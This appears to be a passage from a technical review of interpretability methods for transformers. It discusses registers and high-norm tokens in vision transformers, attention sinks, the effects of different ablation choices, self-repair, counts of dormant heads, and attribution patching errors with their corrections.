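| They occur where neighbouring patches look alike | DINOv2-g, DeiT3-M, OpenCLIP-B | Weak in Swin-S, absent in PVT-b2 |
| They hold little local information | DINOv2-g; for pixels also DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B | Mixed results in Swin-S and PVT-b2 |
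| They hold global information | DINOv2-g, DeiT3-M, OpenCLIP-B | Small advantage in Swin-S, reversed in PVT-b2 |
| Registers clean the maps at no cost in accuracy | DINOv2 | No other model tested |

DINOv2-L may appear to be an exception partly because of where its norms were measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms after the last layer and found few high norms matching the bright spots in the model's attention maps. Jiang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report that norms in this model drop sharply in the last layer, so they measured one layer earlier and found high-norm patches. Distinguishing high attention from high norm is still useful, because a researcher who looks only at output norms can miss a sink.

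The finding about small models corrects a common simplification more than it corrects the original paper. Darcet and colleagues had already noted high-norm patches in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, and they claimed a size effect only for DINOv2. Training method evidently matters as well as size.

The evidence that high-norm patches lose local information is weaker than Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest. In DINOv2-g, a probe correctly predicted the position of 45.5% of ordinary patches and 7.6% of high-norm patches. But in OpenCLIP-B, the probe was slightly more accurate on high-norm patches (8.2% against 6.8%), although its wrong predictions for them were further off, and in DeiT3-M its accuracy was almost equal for the two groups. In PVT-b2, the probe located every high-norm token correctly, which could mean that these tokens encode position very well or just that they nearly always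 occur in the same place.

High-norm patches carried more global information than ordinary patches. A probe on one high-norm patch scored 18 percentage points higher than a probe on one ordinary patch in DINOv2-g, and about 10 points higher in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The difference was only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, as expected for a model with no clear high-norm patches.

### What registers encode

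Registers may do more than provide a constant, even though their vectors look almost the same for every image. In the giant DINOv2 model, Lappe and Giese compared the highest-norm register across images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, but a few huge dimensions dominate this comparison. The normalisation before attention scales those dimensions down, so keys and values can depend on the smaller ones, which may differ from image to image. This explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether high-norm patches carry any information. Some compared whole vectors, while Darcet and colleagues trained probes that could ignore the huge dimensions.

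Registers hold some information about the look of the scene. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identifies concepts in a DINO model that are active only on registers, and these correspond to lighting, motion blur, reflections and artistic style. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026), Drexlin, Hense and Dippel trained decoders to rebuild images from frozen features. Adding four registers to the full set of patches improved FID, a measure of how far the rebuilt images differ statistically from real ones, by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3. The decoder already had every patch, so the registers must contain details that the patches lack or make hard to extract. But registers add little about the object's category. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave them to a classifier that already had the class token and the average patch, accuracy barely changed.

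Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features, on layer 8 of DINOv2-small. They report that register features mostly represent high-level concepts, while features of high-norm patches represent background and texture. Removing the five most active features reduced similarity to the model's normal representation by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches.

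This comparison is not convincing. DINOv2-small has no distinct group of high-norm patches, so Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% with the highest norms, and these are probably ordinary patches. Removing the five least active register features also did nearly as much damage (47.05%), so the damage can't depend much on what the features mean. A more informative test replaced whole registers with their averages. One replacement changed almost nothing, but a second cut the similarity by about half. Varma and colleagues interpret the registers as a shared buffer with little spare capacity, which the model needs regardless of what the image shows.

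### When a clean map is a better explanation

A register can clean up a heatmap without changing what the model predicts. The test-time register in OpenCLIP is the clearest case, because accuracy is the same with and without it. Attention that went to a background patch now goes to a token that isn't part of the image, which the heatmap doesn't show. This changes the map much as deleting a sink and rescaling the other weights would.

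For the last layer, one can write out what such a map leaves out. Ignoring the class token's attention to itself, its vector after the attention step is

$$x'_{\text{class}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \alpha_i v_i}_{\text{on the map}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} \alpha_j v_j + x_{\text{class}}}_{\text{off the map}}$$

where $x_{\text{class}}$ is what the class token had already collected in earlier layers. The map explains the output only if the first sum largely determines it.

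Lappe and Giese tested this by letting the class token attend only to patches or only to registers in the last layer. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, the patches alone gave almost the same relations between images as the full model. In the large and giant versions they did not, and in the giant version the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one image with a particularly clean map, the patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the attention layer's total output, so the two pointed in unrelated directions. Leaving out registers doesn't solve the problem, because in the giant model without them, the class token's vector is nearly final before the last layer and the patches add only small corrections.

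Researchers often judge maps by how well they outline the object. Ma and colleagues turned last-layer attention maps into outlines and measured their average overlap with the true object on 4,276 images:

| Model | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register | Patches can't attend to the class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 55.2% | 52.0% | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 47.4% | 61.4% | 50.5% | 59.9% |

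Trained registers improved the outlines in the giant model but made them worse in the large one. Jiang and colleagues also found that overlap in DINOv2-L was lower with trained registers than without them (33.9% against 38.3%), so a map without bright spots does not always give a better outline. Even a perfect outline would show only that the map matches the object, not that the prediction depends on the object.

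Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested this dependence directly by masking parts of the image. They scored each patch by its similarity to the class token in a model trained on ImageNet labels. Masking the top-scoring half of the patches did not reduce accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, and in 41.5% when the model had registers. The scores measure similarity rather than attention, but they show that background patches can resemble the class token without being needed for the prediction, and that registers can remove the high norms without removing this resemblance. The original DINO has no high-norm patches, yet its highest-scoring patch lay inside the box in only 45.3% of images, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network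 trained in the same way.

A clean map is therefore good evidence about the last layer in models like DINOv2-small and -base, where the patch contribution nearly reproduces the output. For the large and giant models, a researcher should report how much attention goes to the registers and how much of the output comes from earlier layers. If these two sources supply most of the output, the researcher has to trace them back through the network to the patches that their information came from. Masking those patches can then show whether the prediction depends on them.

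## Ablation: what removing a head measures

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a part of the model, just as masking tests whether it depends on part of an image. But the researcher also has to decide what to put in place of the ablated part.

### What each kind of ablation removes

The output of a head with a resting state has two parts:

$$h(x) = c + r(x)$$

Here $c$ is the constant default output, and $r(x)$ is the change in output when the head becomes active, including the part of the default that the head stops writing. $r(x)$ is zero while the head is dormant.

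Suppose a head is dormant on 95% of inputs, and on the other 5% its output changes by a vector $u$. Its average output is then $c + 0.05u$. The table shows how four replacements change the residual stream:

| Replacement for the head's output | Dormant (95% of inputs) | Active (5% of inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes $c$ | Removes $c + u$ |
| Mean output, $c + 0.05u$ | Adds $0.05u$ | Removes $0.95u$ |
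| Output on a random other input | Adds $u$ in 5% of cases | Removes $u$ in 95% of cases |
| Default output, $c$ | No change | Removes $u$ |

Replacing the head's output with its default, $c$, is the only ablation that removes $u$ where the head wrote it and changes nothing elsewhere. If the sink has a tiny value vector, $c$ is almost zero, and zero ablation does the same. This is probably why zeroing the Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia text did so little harm there. Heimersheim and Nanda's objection that zero is arbitrary doesn't apply to such a head, because its default output is almost zero. If $c$ is large, zero ablation does damage even on inputs where the head is dormant.

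Mean ablation preserves $c$, but it adds a small amount of $u$ wherever the head was dormant. If the head writes nothing when dormant ($c = 0$), the model receives $0.05u$ on the 95% of inputs where it should receive nothing. This is usually harmless for one head. But if a researcher ablates 20 heads that all write in the direction of $u$, the additions sum to a full $u$ on every input, including those on which all 20 heads were dormant. Circuit tests run this risk because they ablate everything outside the circuit at once.

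Resample ablation uses only vectors that the head writes, but often puts them on the wrong input. In the example, 4.75% of replacements delete $u$ where it belongs and another 4.75% insert it where it doesn't. Half of the changes are therefore insertions, which don't measure what the model loses without the head. With $c = 0$, the average squared change in the head's output is $0.095\,\|u\|^2$ for resample ablation, $0.05\,\|u\|^2$ for zero ablation and $0.0475\,\|u\|^2$ for mean ablation. Among constant replacements, the mean always gives the smallest average squared change. But later layers are not linear, so the smallest change in the residual stream doesn't necessarily damage the prediction least.

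The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose a head is active only on computer code and writes nearly the same vector on all of it. If a researcher tests the head on code and also averages its output over code, the mean is $c + u$. Mean ablation then changes almost nothing, so the head looks irrelevant to code. Using an average over general text instead removes most of $u$ and may do serious damage. The results are compatible because the first shows only that the head doesn't help distinguish one piece of code from another.

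### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can harm the model. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their example is a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two possible inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$ (about 0.69). Replacing the component's value with its value on the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

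To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output of a component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{A \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_{A \leftarrow a}(x)$ is its prediction when $A$ outputs $a$ instead, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The search for $a^*$ uses gradient descent, starting from the mean.

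No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as $a^*$. All these methods delete the same information, which is everything the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

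Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts of the "John and Mary" type. They ablated each of its 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. Their comparison includes counterfactual ablation, which inserts the component's output on the same sentence with different names:

| Method | Average damage | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
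|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation comes from the choice of zero rather than from lost information. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so rescaling its scores would not correct them. Optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking and doesn't require a matched sentence for every prompt. Such sentences are hard to construct for many tasks.

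In Li and Janson's experiments, all prompts start with the same padding token, so each component always writes the same vector at the first position. Ablating a component there would remove no information about the prompt, but it could disturb the sink that later heads depend on. They therefore treat the position as a structural part of the architecture and leave it unchanged in both zero and optimal ablation.

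GPT-2's first MLP writes the massive activations behind the sink, so setting its output to zero at every position would disturb the resting state of many later heads, much as deleting massive activations does in Llama-2-7B. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting damage for evidence of what the MLP contributes to the other tokens. Mean ablation avoids this problem if the researcher averages each position separately, since averaging preserves the MLP's constant output at the first position. Neither approach protects sinks that form later in a text, such as the one at the first full stop in Llama-2-7B.

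Optimal ablation may bring in mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task, because $a^*$ is chosen to preserve the predictions. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms that could do the same job. The existence of heads that are inactive on some inputs and active on others weakens this argument, because the model already needs those heads elsewhere and keeping them takes no extra capacity.

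### When the method changes the conclusion

The choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit looks good. Li and Janson compared a circuit worked out by hand for the "John and Mary" task with circuits from an automatic search. When they used mean, resample or counterfactual ablation on everything outside the circuit, the search found smaller circuits for which the ablation did 84–85% less damage than for the hand-made one. With optimal ablation, the damage for the best circuit of the same size was only 29% less. The hand-made circuit therefore looks nearly optimal under optimal ablation but poor under the other three methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-made circuit is based on a careful study of how the model does the task.

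Small differences between circuits are especially sensitive to the method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models use different components to copy rare words than to copy common ones. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of unrelated words in which a passage begins to repeat, so the models could predict the next word by copying. They then searched for a separate circuit for each of four ranges of word frequency and for a control with mixed frequencies.

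Some connections were specialised, appearing in only one of the five circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these to the connections that all five circuits shared, and measured how much accuracy rose on each range. Specialised connections should help most on the range they came from. With resample ablation of everything else, their advantage there was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and was statistically significant in all five models. With zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and reversed direction in two models. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model.

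Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the advantage. The zero-ablation result supports this only weakly, because accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance, where small differences can't show. Mean ablation is a better test, since it left the circuits with 14–68% accuracy. Even with resampling, the advantage was minor compared with the general benefit of the extra connections, which raised accuracy by 12 to 76 points depending on the model.

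The connections that seemed specific to one word-frequency range came disproportionately from heads that attend to BOS or spread their attention widely. Only 1–2% of these connections reappeared in every repeat of the search with new prompts. The heads contributed to the task about equally at every word frequency, so their presence in one circuit and absence from another was mostly noise.

Large effects can be much more robust to the choice of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks after each removal. The tasks were addition, logic, the "John and Mary" task and three multiple-choice tests. Each circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs that a gradient-based estimate ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. Across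 all 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

Their main finding also held under both methods. Removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. This agreement makes it unlikely that zero ablation caused the damage simply by destroying the sink, because mean ablation leaves the first position intact in models that start every text with BOS. However, one of the components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B is a sink head, head 10 of layer 4.

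When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the correlation fell to 0.86. A task's own circuit then mattered more than the others by 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. The effect has the same direction under both methods, but its size differs. A single ablation method is therefore not enough to establish differences of only a few points, such as those between the word-frequency circuits.

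### How many heads are dormant?

Researchers suspected that models have more heads than they need before the research on sinks began. In 2019, two groups removed many heads from translation models with little loss of quality. But they removed the same heads for all inputs, so their results do not show how many heads are unused on a particular input.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured this in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared six ways to recognise a dormant head:

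| What they measured | When a head counts as dormant |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low, so attention falls on few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Small |
| Average length of all value vectors | Small |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head's output over all tokens | Small |

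They used each measure both raw and divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, giving 12 scores. The division matters because typical lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

The test was MMLU, with five worked examples before each question. While the model processed a question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculated the score of every head, set the output of all heads beyond a threshold to zero and let the computation continue. They did this afresh for each input, so the set of removed heads could change from one question to the next. By varying the threshold, they found how many heads they could remove on average while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original:

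| Model | Removable by attention to the first token | Removable by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average length of a head's output relative to its layer was the most successful score, allowing the most removals in 8 of the 14 models. Attention to the first token was best in 3. A researcher who relies on first-token attention would miss, on average, more than 7% of a model's heads.

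This comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because the right-hand column shows the best of 11 for each model, chosen on the same exam. But the advantage doesn't come only from that selection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for relative output length alone in three models, where using it allowed them to remove 8.6% of heads on average, against 2.6% for first-token attention. Measuring the output after multiplication by $W_O$ gave nearly the same result, 8.3%.

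The scores also disagree about which heads are dormant. In Llama-3.1-8B, when each score selected about 10% of the heads, every score based on outputs or value vectors shared fewer than one in five of its heads with the set that had the highest first-token attention. One reason is that the sink isn't always the first token. In Qwen2.5-7B it tends to be the second token, and OLMo-2 splits its attention between two sinks. In all these cases, a dormant head can be identified by the small norm of its output.

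First-token attention also depends heavily on the length of the text. It usually declines as more tokens compete for attention, and MMLU prompts with five examples have about 3,000 tokens. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of only 0.077 average attention weight on MMLU, compared with 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A head with 7.7% of its attention on the first token may be fully active, which may explain why removing such heads did harm. The thresholds for relative output length were much more stable, at 0.457 and 0.435.

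Those thresholds also show that a removable head can still have a substantial output. At 0.457, the score selects heads with outputs up to almost half the average length for their layer. Accuracy in this model held up even after more than 15% of heads were removed, so some of those heads must have written sizable vectors. Perhaps these vectors didn't affect the answer, or other heads compensated for their removal.

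Conversely, the census misses dormant heads whose default output is a large constant, since it identifies dormant heads by their small outputs. This could help explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, while Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in a model of that size give BOS at least 80% of their attention. The two groups also used different texts, which may explain part of the gap.

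The share of removable heads was higher on two other tests. Accuracy stayed within 1% after removing an average of 21% of heads on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution. Results for single models are less reliable. On PIQA, first-token attention identified no removable heads in Llama-3.1-8B but 31% in its instruction-tuned version, even though fine-tuning hardly changed the attention scores. The criterion depends on when accuracy crosses a 1% line, so small fluctuations can evidently change the result a lot.

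All three benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that the model answers in a single step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer answers, where wrongly removing one head could cause an error that affects everything the model writes afterwards. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, if some become right and others wrong. An average over all tokens can make a head look inactive even if it does something important at ten of 3,000 positions.

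The 12% figure is an average over inputs, so it doesn't mean that 12% of a model's heads are useless and could be permanently deleted. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed three texts to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct at increasing lengths, the share of heads classed as dormant changed even within a single text. Calling a head dormant therefore requires specifying the input, and calling it unimportant requires evidence from many kinds of input.

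### Self-repair

Even on a single input, ablating an important head may have little effect, because later heads can compensate for its removal. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe two studies from 2023 that documented this. McGrath and colleagues ablated important attention heads and found that backup heads increased their contributions, which they called the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues observed similar backups in GPT-2 small's circuit for the "John and Mary" task.

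Sinks offer a simple explanation of how a backup head can stay inactive until it is needed. If an earlier head has already supplied the answer, a later head's query may match the relevant token only weakly, so the later head attends to the sink. When ablation removes the earlier head's output, the later head's query changes, and it attends to the relevant token instead and copies it.

In an invented example, head A adds 3 to the correct answer's logit. Head B, in a later layer, adds 3 times its attention weight on the relevant token. Its score for the sink is 6, and its score for the relevant token is 9 without any signal from A but only 4 with the full signal. Leaving out all other tokens, softmax gives these results:

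| Intervention | A adds | B's attention to the relevant token | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12% | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Set A's output to zero | 0 | 95% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Set A's output to zero and freeze B's attention | 0 | 12% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Halve A's output | 1.5 | 62% | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Zero-ablating A reduces the logit by only 0.5, although A supplied 3.0 of the original 3.4. Ablating B alone reduces it by 0.4. The two effects add up to less than a third of what the heads provide together, so a researcher who tests one head at a time could dismiss both. The last row shows that self-repair also depends on what replaces A's output. If mean ablation left half of A's signal in place, B would compensate fully and A would appear to have no effect.

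Freezing means holding the other heads' attention weights at their values from the ordinary run, so that dormant heads cannot become active. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that this more than halved the number of heads whose activity they had to alter to change the model's output. One would expect this if other heads normally counteract the intervention by shifting their attention. But the reduction doesn't directly measure self-repair, because freezing also blocks attention changes unrelated to compensation.

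Some compensation remains even when attention is frozen, because the model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. Removing one vector therefore enlarges the rest. If the ablated head's vector has length 3 and is at right angles to a remainder of length 4, the total length falls from 5 to 4, and normalisation makes the remainder 25% larger. If the remainder already favoured the correct answer, it now does so more strongly, even though the other heads do nothing different. To exclude this effect, a researcher also has to freeze the scaling factor.

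Self-repair may also have inflated Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' count of dormant heads. They scored each layer during the same run in which they zeroed heads in earlier layers. A later head that became active in response would have had a large output norm and escaped removal, so it could have compensated for the missing heads. Some heads may therefore count as removable because the model had a replacement, rather than because they were dormant.

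Whether to freeze depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the example, the drop of 3.0 with B's attention frozen describes how the model produced this answer. The drop of 0.5 without freezing predicts the effect of deleting head A. If a developer removed A to suppress a harmful behaviour, most of the behaviour would remain, even though A had been its main source.

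## Activation patching and automated circuit discovery

Activation patching takes its replacement from a second prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a constant as in ablation. As before, a head's output is $h(x) = c + r(x)$, its default plus a change that is zero while the head is dormant. Patching the head from prompt A into a run on prompt B changes the residual stream by

$$h(A) - h(B) = r(A) - r(B)$$

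Patching cancels a head's default output, so it is safer than zero ablation for heads with a large default, but it can't measure anything the default contributes.

### What the two prompts share

If both prompts start with the same token, that token's activations are identical at every layer, because it can attend only to itself. Copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. The same is true of every position before the first difference between the prompts. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a comparison of patching methods, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) therefore count only positions that the difference can affect, and they never patch the start-of-text token.

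A model can depend on such a position even when the position's patching score is zero. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set at most four massive activations to zero in Llama-2-7B, the model's predictions collapsed. But copying the first token's massive activation between two texts that start with the same word would have had no effect.

Heads can also go uncredited later in the prompt. The table shows what a patch from A into B adds to the residual stream, for a head that can write the vectors $u$ and $w$ on top of its default:

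| Head on prompt A | Head on prompt B | Change from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Dormant | 0 |
| Writes $u$ | Dormant | $u$ |
| Writes $u$ | Writes $u$ | 0 |
| Writes $u$ | Writes $w$ | $u - w$ |

The score is zero for a head that does nothing on either prompt, and also for a head that does the same essential work on both. In the pair "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", a head that detects that the next word should be a city would score zero. That is appropriate for studying how the model tells the two landmarks apart, but not for studying how it completes the sentence. To distinguish an inactive head from one that does the same work on both prompts, a researcher can measure the head's output on either prompt.

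This has happened in research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 2B lists of examples, such as countries and their capitals, with separator characters between the items. Cho and colleagues had earlier found that zeroing connections to and from separators lowered performance, and suggested that the separators pass on the content of each example.

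Bakalova and colleagues cut such connections differently, by substituting keys and values from a prompt that had random words in place of the examples but kept the separators. With ten examples in the prompt, this lowered accuracy by at most eight percentage points on any of five tasks. The separators may still matter because they mark the prompt as having a regular layout, which the substitute prompt preserves but zeroing destroys. Cho and colleagues used a different layout, so both results could be correct.

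Badly matched prompts can also create effects unrelated to the task. If an idle head's attention score for the sink is 7.5 higher than for any other token, the head puts about 5% of its attention on the other tokens when 100 tokens are in view, but only about 1% when 20 are. Comparing a long prompt with a short one would make this head seem to respond to the task, although only the number of tokens differs.

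Different templates can move the sink. Llama-2-7B uses the first full stop as a second sink. Suppose that full stop is the eighth token of prompt A and the twelfth of prompt B. Patching the residual stream at the eighth position from A into B then copies a massive activation onto an ordinary word, which probably becomes a new sink. Many later heads would shift their attention to it, and the output could change even if both prompts have the same answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying a whole layer reproduces the full difference between two outputs, but their proof requires prompts of equal length with aligned positions and the same padding. If a researcher can't match the prompts this closely, a useful control is a pair with the same mismatch in length or template but no difference in the task.

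### Why gradients miss an idle head

Attribution patching inherits all of these limits and adds an error of its own. Let $M$ be the measured output, usually a difference between two logits, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be an activation's values on the two prompts. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a_B)\cdot(a_A - a_B)$$

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation on prompt B, and the method assumes the effect keeps growing at this rate all the way to $a_A$. Softmax breaks this assumption. By the earlier formula for gradients through the attention scores, the head's output $o$ changes with the score of token $j$ at the rate $\alpha_j(v_j - o)$. In an idle head, this rate is close to zero for the sink, and also for every other token because their weights $\alpha_j$ are tiny. A patch to a query or key can change the head's output only through the scores, so its estimated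 effect is also tiny.

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, a sink with a score of 5 and a value of 0, and a content token with a value of 1. The content token's score is 0 on prompt B, where the head is idle, and 8 on prompt A. The head's output is 0.007 on B and 0.953 on A, so replacing the score on B with the one from A changes the output by 0.946. The gradient of the output with respect to that score on B is 0.007 × 0.993, about 0.0066. Multiplying this by the score change of 8 gives an estimated output change of 0.053, which is about 18 times too small.

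In the other direction, the true change is −0.946. The gradient on A is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, and the estimate is −0.36, only 2.6 times too small. This estimate is closer because the gradient comes from the prompt on which the head is active. Neither estimate is good, but a researcher who computes both and sees them disagree strongly knows that something is wrong.

An error this large can leave a head out of a circuit. If a search keeps only components that account for at least 2% of the total effect, a head with a true share of 30% would appear to have 1.7% and be excluded.

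The same problem can affect components in earlier layers. If an earlier head writes the signal that activates this head, the gradient for the earlier head's output must pass through the same saturated softmax. Attribution patching then underestimates both heads, unless the signal also reaches the output by another route.

### Correcting the gradient

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an early remedy, AtP*, in 2024. For patches to queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after the head. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) also compute the head's changed output in full before they apply a gradient. In the example, this approach gives the correct change of 0.946 at the head's output, but it doesn't help if the patched component is in an earlier layer, because the gradient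 must still pass through the idle head.

Integrated gradients can deal with both cases, because it averages gradients along the path from one activation to the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta = a_A - a_B$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a_B$. The program never has to build this matrix, because a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into equal steps and apply the correction at each one. Applied to the two-token example, the methods give these estimates:

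| Method | Content score raised from 0 to 8 | Content score lowered from 8 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.946 | −0.946 |
| Attribution patching | 0.053 | −0.361 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.263 | −1.670 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.972 | −0.961 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.947 | −0.947 |

A single correction from the idle state multiplies the estimate by five but still leaves it far below the true value. From the active state, a single correction overshoots the true value by 77%. Five smaller steps bring the estimate within 3% of the true value in both directions.

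Zhang and Wang found much the same pattern in real models. They patched the outputs of attention heads and, in most models, MLP neurons, and compared each estimate with the exact result. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
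|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "John and Mary" | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "John and Mary" | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, "John and Mary" | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction more than doubled the error.

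The last two rows are puzzling. For a smooth function, the gradients along the path add up exactly to the true effect, so the error of both multi-step methods should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Yet the two methods agree with each other and remain far from the exact result. In Pythia-410M, the error stayed above 17% even with about 40 backward passes per head. The cause may be something other than the network's curvature, such as a mismatch in how the exact effects were measured. Until someone explains the error, researchers should check the most important components with exact patching, whichever estimate they use to find candidates.

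Zhang and Wang also suggest distrusting the first-order estimate when the second-order term is more than 0.3 times its size. In a deeply idle head, the first and second derivatives of the attention weight are nearly equal, so this ratio is about half the change in the score, however faint the gradient is. In the example, the ratio is roughly 4. On Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. False alarms only waste computation. However, calculating the ratio requires the second-order term, so the check saves little computation unless the researcher plans to use the more computationally intensive multi-step correction.

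Their criticism of earlier remedies is less convincing for attention. They argue that fixes such as AtP* fail because the error arises mostly in later layers, not in the patched component. Their main evidence is that a correction based on the curvature of a single MLP neuron's activation function produced errors above 750%. But they left AtP* out of the comparison and did not patch queries or keys, where its exact softmax calculation should help most.

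### How circuit studies treat BOS

Bakalova and colleagues cut every connection that involves BOS before they test a circuit. To cut a connection, they replace BOS's keys and values with those from the corrupted prompt. If BOS opens both prompts, the vectors are identical, so the replacement has no effect and every head can still attend to BOS as usual. Replacing the keys and values with zeros instead would disable the sink and probably ruin the circuits, since many models perform badly without their sink.

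With ten examples in the prompt, Bakalova and colleagues' circuits keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy. Part of that performance may depend on the BOS sink, which the circuit diagrams leave out. The omission matters little for tracing how the examples influence the answer, but a diagram without BOS can't show what makes a head move its attention off BOS. The researchers also took the heads that collect information from the examples and replaced their keys or queries with those from another prompt for the same task. Accuracy changed by no more than four points, so these heads don't seem to give more weight to examples that resemble the question. But both prompts had the same layout, so the test can't show whether the layout shifts the heads' attention away from BOS.

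Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, set attention to BOS aside in a different way. They studied sums that are all wrong by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", after which Gemma-2 9B often continues "3+3=" with "7". They used path patching, a variant that limits a patch's effect to chosen routes through the model, and contrasted these prompts with ordinary sums. The resulting circuit has three groups of heads:

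- Previous-token heads sit at each answer in the examples and attend to the equals sign before it. They appear to register that the answer is not the expected one.
- Function induction heads sit at the last equals sign and attend to the earlier answers. Each contributes a part of the "add one" operation.
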